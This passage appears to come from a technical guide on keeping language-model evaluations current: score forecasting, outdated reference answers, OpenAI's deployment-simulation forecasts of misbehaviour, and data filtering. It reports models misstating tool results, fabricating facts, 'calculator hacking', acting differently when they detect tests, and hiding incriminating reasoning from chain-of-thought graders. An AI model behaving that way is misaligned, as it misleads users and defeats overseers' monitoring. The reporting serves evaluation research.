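|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 76 | 6 | 75 | 0 |
| Latest score | 72 | 2 | 73 | 2 |
| Exponential smoothing | 73.75 | 3.75 | 74.25 | 0.75 |
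| Linear trend | 69.7 | 0.3 | 73.5 | 1.5 |

The average of past scores is the worst forecast for model A, whose scores are drifting, and the best for model B, whose scores only fluctuate. Exponential smoothing is a compromise for a developer who doesn't know whether a model's scores are drifting or only fluctuating.

Thomas and colleagues also used Chronos-2, a neural network pretrained on many time series. It forecasts from the past scores without anyone having to choose α.

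### How much forecasting helps

The table gives the average error of each method's forecasts for the next period, in percentage points:

| Method | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
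| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using the latest score instead of the average reduced the error by about a third for yearly scores, a fifth for monthly scores, and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. In absolute terms, the improvement on LiveCodeBench was 7 points, which would be hard to ignore, but the yearly improvement was only about 1 point, which is too small to matter for many decisions.

Smoothing helps more with monthly scores because they are based on fewer items. The legal dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no examples a year, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points if it is yearly and about 1.7 if it is monthly. Using the latest score as the forecast keeps all of that noise. Exponential smoothing did almost as well as Chronos-2 on both yearly and monthly scores, so most teams can make these forecasts in a spreadsheet.

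The LiveCodeBench result may also have arisen because models' training data included some of the older problems, which would inflate their early scores and any average that included them. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only problems released after each model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. The latest score still reduced the error by 39%, so the presence of older problems in the training data can explain only a small part of its advantage.

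### Choosing between models

A better forecast is useful if it leads to a better choice of model. For each forecasting method, Thomas and colleagues chose the model with the highest forecast, then measured regret, which is how far that model scored below the best model in the next period. With yearly scores, the time-aware methods roughly halved the share of choices with a regret above 2 points.

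The plain average failed worst on a dataset in which models sort preprints by subject from their titles. The average selected Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Llama's lead on the oldest titles kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it.

With monthly scores, Chronos-2 still improved the choice of model, but using only the latest score led to a worse choice than using the plain average. This is because many forecasting errors are the same for every model, so they don't change the ranking. Suppose two models will score 70 and 68 next month. Forecasts of 73 and 71 are both off by 3 points but rank the models correctly, while forecasts of 68.5 and 69.5 are off by only 1.5 points but rank them in the wrong order.

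Thomas and colleagues subtracted the average error across all 19 models to separate the error the models share, which doesn't affect their ranking, from the error that differs between them. Using the latest monthly score reduced the error by 19.8% before the subtraction but only 3.3% after it, so most of the improvement was in the shared error. For Chronos-2, the reduction was 38.2% before the subtraction and 23.3% after it.

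One remedy is to forecast the difference between two models' scores instead of each score, because anything that makes a month's prompts harder for both models then cancels out. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) compare models this way in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* and use a knockout tournament to choose among several.

### How many past months to combine

Han and colleagues also address how much old data to include when estimating a model's current score. More months reduce sampling noise but bring in prompts that are less like today's. Suppose a developer scores 200 prompts a month, individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the true score changes by a constant amount each month. The typical error (root mean square) of the pooled average is then:

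| Months combined | True score changes by 1 point a month | True score changes by 0.1 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 11.5 | 1.2 |

A window of two or three months is best under the faster drift, and one of ten months is best under the slower drift. The developer doesn't know the drift in advance, so Han and colleagues' method estimates it by comparing windows of different lengths. If the ten-month average differs from the two-month average by more than sampling noise can explain, the method treats the excess as evidence of drift. It then chooses the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and sampling error. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best window's error.

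### Reference answers that expire

Giving recent prompts more weight does not correct reference answers that are out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge, published between 2017 and 2023, against information online in July 2025. It considered only questions whose answers change with time, such as which country has the most people, and found that between 24% and 64% of the reference answers no longer matched.

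A model that gives the current answer is marked wrong if the benchmark's answer is outdated. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17% to 24% of the questions with outdated answers, depending on the benchmark. Models with less up-to-date knowledge lose fewer points this way, so outdated answers can also distort a ranking.

The percentages are approximate because some apparent changes are search errors. In a manual check, the automatic search had extracted the right answer from its evidence about 90% of the time. The 64% comes from BoolQ, which normally supplies a passage with each question. An answer that agrees with the passage is arguably still correct, even if the world has since changed.

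An evaluation can remain usable even after its underlying documents change a lot. *Still Fresh?*, by Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), examines 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. Between October 2024 and October 2025, LangChain's own collection of documents and code shrank by 67%. Yet the ten related collections that Kuissi and colleagues searched still supported every key fact in the answers to 202 of the questions, because much of the material had moved or also existed elsewhere.

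They ranked 14 search models on both versions, after a language model had judged again which documents were relevant. The rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.978, 0.846 and 0.692 on three measures, which means that 1, 7 and 14 of the 91 possible pairs of models changed order. The benchmark therefore remained useful for ranking, though less so on the third measure, which counts how many of the key facts the results cover.

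This result covers only changes in documents, because the questions stayed the same. The test was whether the documents still supported the old answers, not whether a programmer in 2025 should follow those answers.

### Recent training data

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether training data should be chosen for recency. They pretrained models either on all web text up to a given year or on only the last five years of it, then measured perplexity on text from the following year. Training on only the last five years usually lowered perplexity on web pages and biomedical abstracts but made no clear difference on scientific preprints.

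Evaluating on the latest year's text identified the better of the two training sets in 97% of cases. For web pages, evaluating on five-year-old text did so only 51% of the time, which is about chance. An outdated evaluation set can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong training data as well as the wrong model.

Thomas and colleagues continued pretraining on a single year's text. The latest year was always best for biomedical abstracts, but for preprints it was best in only 12 of 18 cases. They recommend sampling older text less often instead of discarding it.

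Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to name the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. They compared training on expert-labelled examples from the latest year with training on an equal number from all earlier years. The latest year's examples gave higher accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities in all 20 combinations of year and training-set size, by 2.63 points on average. Both sets came from the same database, so the experiment doesn't show whether recent labels are more useful than better-checked ones.

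The order of training data can matter as well as its age. Developers normally shuffle pretraining text. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained one 6-billion-parameter model on shuffled web pages and another on pages in date order. The two did about equally well on general tests, but on multiple-choice questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a sports team, the shuffled model's accuracy fell almost to chance for 2024, although its training data extended into that year. The model trained in date order was more accurate on recent facts but had lost accuracy on some older ones.

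The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ordered model also saw pages from 2018, 2019 and 2025. However, copies saved at earlier stages of its training each did best on the year just before their latest data, which suggests that the order itself had an effect. Several open models from other developers declined on recent years much as the shuffled model did. A model's training cutoff is therefore a poor guide to how current its knowledge is, and developers should test it on recent facts.

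### From dated documents to user queries

The forecasting results come from patents, court cases, papers and similar material, not from user queries. Queries may change faster, for example when a product adds a feature, or more slowly, since people need help with cover letters every year. The only comparison over time in LENS was of training data, and the effect was modest.

Many of the items from the later period in the forecasting study also predate the models' training cutoffs, so a model may have learned about that period before anyone forecast its score on it. In real use, queries keep arriving after the cutoff, which could make scores change faster. But Thomas and colleagues gave the models no web access, and an assistant that can search should lose less on recent facts.

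A developer can find out how quickly a product's evaluation data go out of date by scoring one model on random samples of the product's queries from each of the past 12 months. If older samples predict the latest month's score as well as recent ones do, the developer doesn't need to refresh the evaluation set often.

### A rule for refreshing an evaluation set

Thomas and colleagues leave the timing of new evaluations to future work. The following rule applies their results to user queries and is untested as a whole:

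1. Record when a user sent each prompt and when someone last checked its reference answer.
2. Each month, score the deployed model on a random sample of new queries.
3. Estimate current performance with exponential smoothing or a short window of recent months.
4. Keep a fixed core of prompts for comparing models over time.
5. Compare each forecast with the score that follows, and run a full re-test when the errors exceed their normal range.

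If the stored prompts are dated, a developer can run a new model on all of them at once and see how its score varies with their age, without waiting a year for scores to accumulate. The model's scores on the older prompts may be too high if its training data included those prompts.

The fixed core, unlike the monthly samples, is for comparing models over time. If a model scores 78 on January's queries and its successor scores 81 on June's, the difference could come from the model or from the queries. Running both models on the same core isolates the effect of the model. The core will become less typical of current use, so scores on it should not be used to estimate what users experience. Its time-sensitive reference answers also need regular checks, and after any correction the developer should rescore the older models' answers too.

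The normal range of forecast errors depends on the sample size. In the earlier example of 200 prompts a month, each monthly score has a standard error of 2.1 points. Without drift, exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 produces forecast errors with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so a single error above 5 points is worth investigating.

A slow drift is harder to notice. If the true score falls by 1 point a month, each forecast is too high by only about 2 points on average. The developer should therefore also track the average error over six months, keeping the plus and minus signs. Without drift, this average should usually stay within about 1 point of zero.

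A full re-test means drawing a larger sample of recent queries, labelling them by type, checking the reference answers and scoring the candidate models again. For a coding product, the LiveCodeBench results suggest running a full re-test every few months, even if no alarm has been triggered. Once a year is probably enough for tasks like those in most of the other datasets, where errors grew by a few points over four years.

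## Testing a new model on recent user conversations

A developer with existing users can avoid the gap between evaluation prompts and user queries by testing on the queries themselves. The developer takes recent conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and grades it. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with real use. They measured unwanted behaviour, but a developer could measure the quality of ordinary answers the same way by changing the grading method.

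### How the simulation works

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, using only users who allow it.
2. Remove account identifiers and personal details automatically.
3. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message. Delete everything after it, starting with the current model's reply.
4. Have the candidate model write the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those in the product.
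5. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add any to the list.
6. Grade the replies for each kind on the list. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
7. After release, grade a sample of the model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asks the old model for a packing list, then asks for a shorter version. If the sample includes the second message, the new model receives both messages and the old model's list, then writes its own shorter version.

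Because the sample consists of messages, the forecast is for the share of replies that go wrong. To forecast the share of conversations that go wrong, a developer should sample conversations.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, to grade replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misstating what a tool returned. For those nine, the grader also read the candidate model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought.

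### The data and the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast a model's behaviour by replaying conversations from the previous release.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they filed forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main GPT-5.4 results therefore come from forecasts that were finalized after the release but without knowledge of the real rates.

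The study measures accuracy by multiplicative error:

error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast)

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A ratio is more informative than a difference here because the most common behaviour in GPT-5.4 was almost 150 times as common as the rarest. An error of 5 per 100,000 would hardly matter for the most common behaviour but would be very large for the rarest.

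The ratio fails if either rate is zero, so the researchers estimate each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of occurrences in N replies. If a behaviour never occurs in 100,000 replies, its estimated rate is about 0.5 per 100,000.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error over all the forecasts was 1.5. Four of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies:

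| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

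### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI already tests new models on prompts that earlier models handled badly in real conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. However, the rates might still show whether a problem is growing or shrinking.

Over three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

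Three of the challenging prompts' six failures were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so their results could not indicate a direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages.

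The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 11 of the 20 behaviours better, but its average score on the statistical measure chosen in advance was slightly worse. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5, based on the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for each behaviour.

They emphasise that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This contrast is partly due to how the groups are defined, because assuming no change is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and less than 1.5 in the second. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which group a behaviour will fall into.

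The simulation's estimates were closer to the real rates than estimates from challenging prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates. The forecasts they filed before release were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

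A developer can therefore use the previous model's rates as the starting forecast and the simulation as a warning of large changes. Such a warning would have been valuable when misstated tool results tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 itself. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

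forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual)

Suppose replaying the old conversations gives 15 per 100,000, replaying the new ones gives 10, and the actual rate is 20. The first factor is 1.5 (15/10), the second is 0.5 (10/20), and their product is 0.75. The change in conversations raised the forecast and the unrealistic simulation lowered it, so the two errors partly cancelled.

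For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the product. They have since corrected this.

The first factor is a direct estimate of how a shift in conversations changed a measured outcome. The shift changed the rate of the most affected behaviour by a factor of about 2.5 within a few months. Some of this change may not be due to users, because the newer conversations also contain replies from earlier turns by GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.2.

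Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the whole period of the previous release. Rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases, so they suggest using only the latest conversations. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

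A hand-written test covers only failures that someone has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no test for it. The researchers later replayed older conversations, using GPT-5.1 to write the replies, and had a model search those replies for unfamiliar problems. This search found calculator hacking. The researchers know of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from this period.

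Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1, which made it fairly easy to find. The result is only weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer problems.

The search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. If the search detects anything that occurs at least 10 times in the sample, any new kind occurs in at most about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. The evidence for that assumption is weak, since it comes from one retrospective success.

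### Evaluation awareness

An evaluation set can have the right mix of tasks and still give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The mismatch then comes from cues in the prompt, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py, and reweighting the tasks does not remove them.

Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each conversation came from real use or an evaluation. They also had the model check the chains of thought for statements that its alignment was being tested and for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

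| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional evaluations included mathematics, coding, and situations designed to tempt a model into deception or cheating. In those situations, the model's reasoning about grading often seemed to affect what it did. Another model rated this influence on decisions from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 in tests for deception and related behaviour, 72.7 in tests for cheating, and 0.05 in the simulation. They are estimates and do not measure how the behaviour would change without the cues.

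Awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which shares the paper's title, attributes this to unexpected events in real use, such as tool errors or files that change during a conversation, which can make a model suspect a test.

This comparison used the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate normally continues conversations containing its predecessor's replies, whose unfamiliar style might reveal that something is unusual. The results may also differ for newer models. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that mentions of evaluation were much more common in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers should therefore measure evaluation awareness again for each model, using both real and replayed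 conversations.

### Replaying conversations that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can edit files, search the web or send messages. The files and websites may have changed since then, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 could consult four sources:

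- the original conversation, so that a repeated command received the same result as before;
- a copy of the code from the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses;
- read-only connections to network services.

A second copy of GPT-5.4 then read one real and one simulated continuation and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without these sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

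This shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell them apart, but a person or a stronger model might. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, it misbehaved at rates roughly within the margin of error of those in real use. The researchers then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories, but did not report how those forecasts turned out.

The original conversation is less helpful when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, so simulated responses may be least reliable for the models that have changed most.

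### Replaying public conversations

An outside evaluator can't use a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

In the companion study, Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were 1.86 times as large as those from private data, while the averages above give a ratio of 1.4. Their comparison included more models, and their private data came from each model's own users instead of its predecessor's.

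Some errors were much larger than the averages. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. WildChat can therefore be used to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to set a precise limit on a particular risk.

Testing on WildChat prompts is also a weak way to tell which of two models is safer. For a given kind of misbehaviour, it correctly identified the OpenAI model with the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, even though users wrote the prompts long before that model existed.

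Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect ordinary failures, such as overconfidence, more than rare and serious ones.

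An OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's older o3 model barely changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

### What a replay can miss

A better model may attract new users or harder requests that don't appear in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, a coding assistant that gains access to email will receive requests unlike any in last month's logs.

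The replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI's models searched real conversations for signs that users had become unhappy. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and the program deleted entire rows, which became clear only when the user ran it and complained. In another, the model ended eight replies in a row with the same unnecessary question, which would look harmless in any single reply.

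In preliminary tests by Williams and colleagues, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. It also requires a simulated user. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a Carnegie Mellon study that compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Most of the general-purpose simulators also gave customer-service agents higher scores than people did.

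**Rare harms.** To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would have to replay about 30 million. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results would help, but only for failures that the old conversations can trigger.

The same model graded the simulated and the real replies, so its errors could affect both rates. If it missed half of the fabricated facts in both, the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was twice as high. Graders that read the chain of thought may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought.

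OpenAI built the models, chose the categories, supplied the grader and holds the private data. It published several unfavourable results, including a correction that weakened its own case, but outsiders cannot repeat the ChatGPT analysis without the conversations. A replay by another company on its own logs would better test whether the method works elsewhere.

### Permission and privacy

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files.

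People who refuse permission may have more sensitive questions, and business users probably have different tasks. The comparison with real use leaves out the same people, so it cannot reveal the resulting error. A developer who wants to cover them needs another source, such as customers who agree to a separate study or staff who write realistic examples with invented details.

A conversation with names and account numbers removed can still identify someone if it describes their job, town and illness. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting who may read the sample, deleting it after a fixed period, and publishing only totals, as OpenAI did.

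Permission to improve one product may not cover every kind of test. If a company replays old conversations on a new supplier's model, it gives users' data to another business, so it should first check that its agreement with users allows this.

### Later use at OpenAI

OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates from real use would show how well the simulation predicted the difference between the two models.

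### Shadow tests, staged releases and A/B tests

A smaller team can replay a few hundred conversations without OpenAI's equipment. It should have both the current model and the candidate write new replies, instead of comparing the candidate's replies with those in the logs. That way, if the replay leaves out a search tool, for example, both models work without it.

The team also needs detailed logs. *The Missing Layer in AI Reliability*, a HackerNoon article by a developer about his own toolkit, recommends recording the full prompt, the template version, and which model produced the response.

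**Shadow testing** sends each new query to both the current model and the candidate but shows the user only the current model's answer. It uses today's queries and the product's real data, so it is more realistic than a replay. The candidate must not be able to send emails or change records, or it might repeat an action that the current model has already taken. As in a replay, users' later messages respond to the current model's answers, not the candidate's.

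Suppose judges compare the two models' answers to 400 shadow queries, without ties, and prefer the candidate's 55% of the time. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even split. A few hundred queries are enough to detect a clear difference in quality, but not a rare failure.

In a **staged release**, the developer gives the new model to a small group first and expands the group if no serious problems appear. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in a limited preview and planned to continue testing during that period. A staged release is the developer's first chance to observe whole conversations with the new model and see how people react to its mistakes. Some users bear the risk, so the team needs a quick way to return to the old model.

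A small first stage can take a long time to reveal a problem. If a product sends 10,000 replies a day and 1% come from the new model, a failure that affects one reply in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once within about 30 days. At 10%, this drops to about three days. If the first users are volunteers or staff, their results may not apply to other users.

**An A/B test** randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares the groups over the same period. This keeps the season, the news and differences between early and late adopters from distorting the comparison. A staged release can also serve as an A/B test if the team chooses the first users at random and compares them with the rest.

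A/B tests need many users to detect a modest effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

users per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p is the average of the two rates. To detect an increase from 5% to 6% in the share of users who complain, the team needs about 8,300 users, not messages, in each group.

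An A/B test can also show whether the new model changes what people ask, which replaying old conversations cannot. If a source classifier can tell the two groups' queries apart better than chance, the new model probably caused the difference.

The team still needs to choose carefully which outcome to measure, because people may return to a model that flatters them or gives confident wrong answers. Sheahan also found some problems that users apparently did not notice, so the team should also have someone check a random sample of answers from each group for accuracy.

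## What training data quality does for performance on new queries

Testing only measures how well a model serves its users, whereas better training data can improve the model, perhaps even on requests that nobody foresaw. There is strong evidence that careful selection of training data raises benchmark scores. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from quality itself, because most methods score text by how closely it resembles a set of examples, and developers pick those examples partly because they lead to high benchmark scores.

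### What vetting involves

Vetting means removing duplicates and poor text, checking answers, taking out test questions and balancing the topics. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document most of this work for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. One part of their training text began as 238 million academic PDFs:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text and drop files that are unreadable, full of spam or not in English | 160 million |
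| Remove near-duplicates (at least 75% similar) | 156 million |
| Remove documents that expose personal information | 148 million |
| Remove documents with too many tables or numbers, and remaining text in other languages | 108 million |

Removing duplicates makes the remaining text more varied and the model less likely to memorise passages. The choice of deduplication method seems to matter little. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared two methods in *DataComp-LM* and got average scores within 0.2 points of each other.

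Checking answers matters most in instruction tuning, because the model learns to imitate them. Experts can read a few thousand answers, and a language model can screen larger sets for likely mistakes. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models can still reason well after training on step-by-step solutions with a low or moderate amount of noise. Human judgements of quality are less useful for choosing pretraining text, where Li and colleagues found they had only limited value.

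Developers remove test questions from training data to protect the evaluation rather than to improve the model. Li and colleagues looked for pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag together with one of its answer options, then deleted the matching text and retrained the model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Memorised questions had therefore probably not inflated the original scores, although this kind of search misses reworded questions.

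To balance topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mix of text, and scored them all on the same tests. They fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. That mix contained far more science and software than the web does. When they trained a larger model on it, results got worse on only 13 of 54 tests, and never by much.

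However, the best mix depended on the tests. Tests that emphasised mathematics, coding or factual questions led to different mixes, each better for the emphasised skill. A developer whose users mostly want help with letters has no particular reason to copy a mix chosen for its scores on science questions.

### How a quality classifier works

The web contains far too much text for people to grade, so developers train a small program to do it:

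1. Collect documents that seem good, such as encyclopedia articles or clear answers to questions, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues used about 200,000 of each.
2. Turn each document into numbers, using either an embedding or the words and word pairs it contains.
3. Train a classifier to tell the good documents from the ordinary ones.
4. Score every web page from 0 to 1 by its estimated probability of belonging to the good set.
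5. Keep the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10%, and train the language model on them.

This works like the source classifier in a shift test, except that the developer uses its scores to rank pages.

If the classifier is as accurate as possible, a page's score depends on how common that kind of page is in each set:

score = share of good set / (share of good set + share of web)

Suppose encyclopedia-style pages make up 10% of the good set and 5% of the web. Their score is 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67. Step-by-step explanations make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, so their score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The filter therefore selects the explanations first, even though encyclopedia pages are ten times as common in the good set.

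As a result, the selected text may not resemble the good set as a whole. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), using models with 350 million parameters and several good sets. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on school science questions. However, with every good set except one, it eventually made the models worse at predicting text from the good set itself. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

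To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one good set into tenths by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models kept improving on the top tenth but got much worse on the bottom tenth. The classifier had in effect filtered the good set too, discounting the parts that looked like ordinary web text. This explains why training on filtered web pages can work better than training on the good set, even when the good set is large enough. A team that pays for more "good" documents may therefore gain less than one that improves its filter.

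They also propose a test of whether a score measures general quality. If it does, a model trained on cleaner text should sometimes do better even on dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They observed this when they mixed clean and dirty documents themselves, but not when they ranked pages by classifier score. They conclude that the classifier score is closer to a measure of style or subject. Most of the experiments used a single benchmark, and the models were small, so larger models might behave differently.

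A filter can also remove the kind of language that users write. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifiers may discard good text in dialect or colloquial language. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, reports that filtering usually helps, but that in one study aggressive filtering lowered performance on a wide range of tasks because the examples of good text were unrepresentative. Many people write to a chatbot the way they talk, so a filter that favours polished prose could widen the gap between training text and user queries.

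### DataComp-LM and later filtering results

Comparisons of training data are often hard to interpret because the models differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues avoided this by fixing the model and training recipe at each size and changing only the data. They drew on 240 trillion tokens of web text and ran 416 experiments. Results from models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated closely with results from models with 7 billion (0.956), so a team can compare datasets on the smaller models, which take less compute to train.

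In the smaller models, adding a quality classifier raised the average score on 22 tests from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The choice of good examples made a larger difference. With 7-billion-parameter models, the scores were:

| Examples of good text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular posts that explain things simply | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages | 37.5 |
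| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| The collection of web pages | 34.7 |

A dataset made without a quality classifier scored 36.9 in a separate comparison at the same size. The two comparisons are not exactly alike, but they suggest that poorly chosen examples can cancel the benefit of filtering.

The best examples looked like a chatbot's answers to questions and were not the most scholarly ones. Many of the tests also consist of questions, so the 3.5-point advantage over the next-best choice could come from clearer writing, a closer match to the tests, or both.

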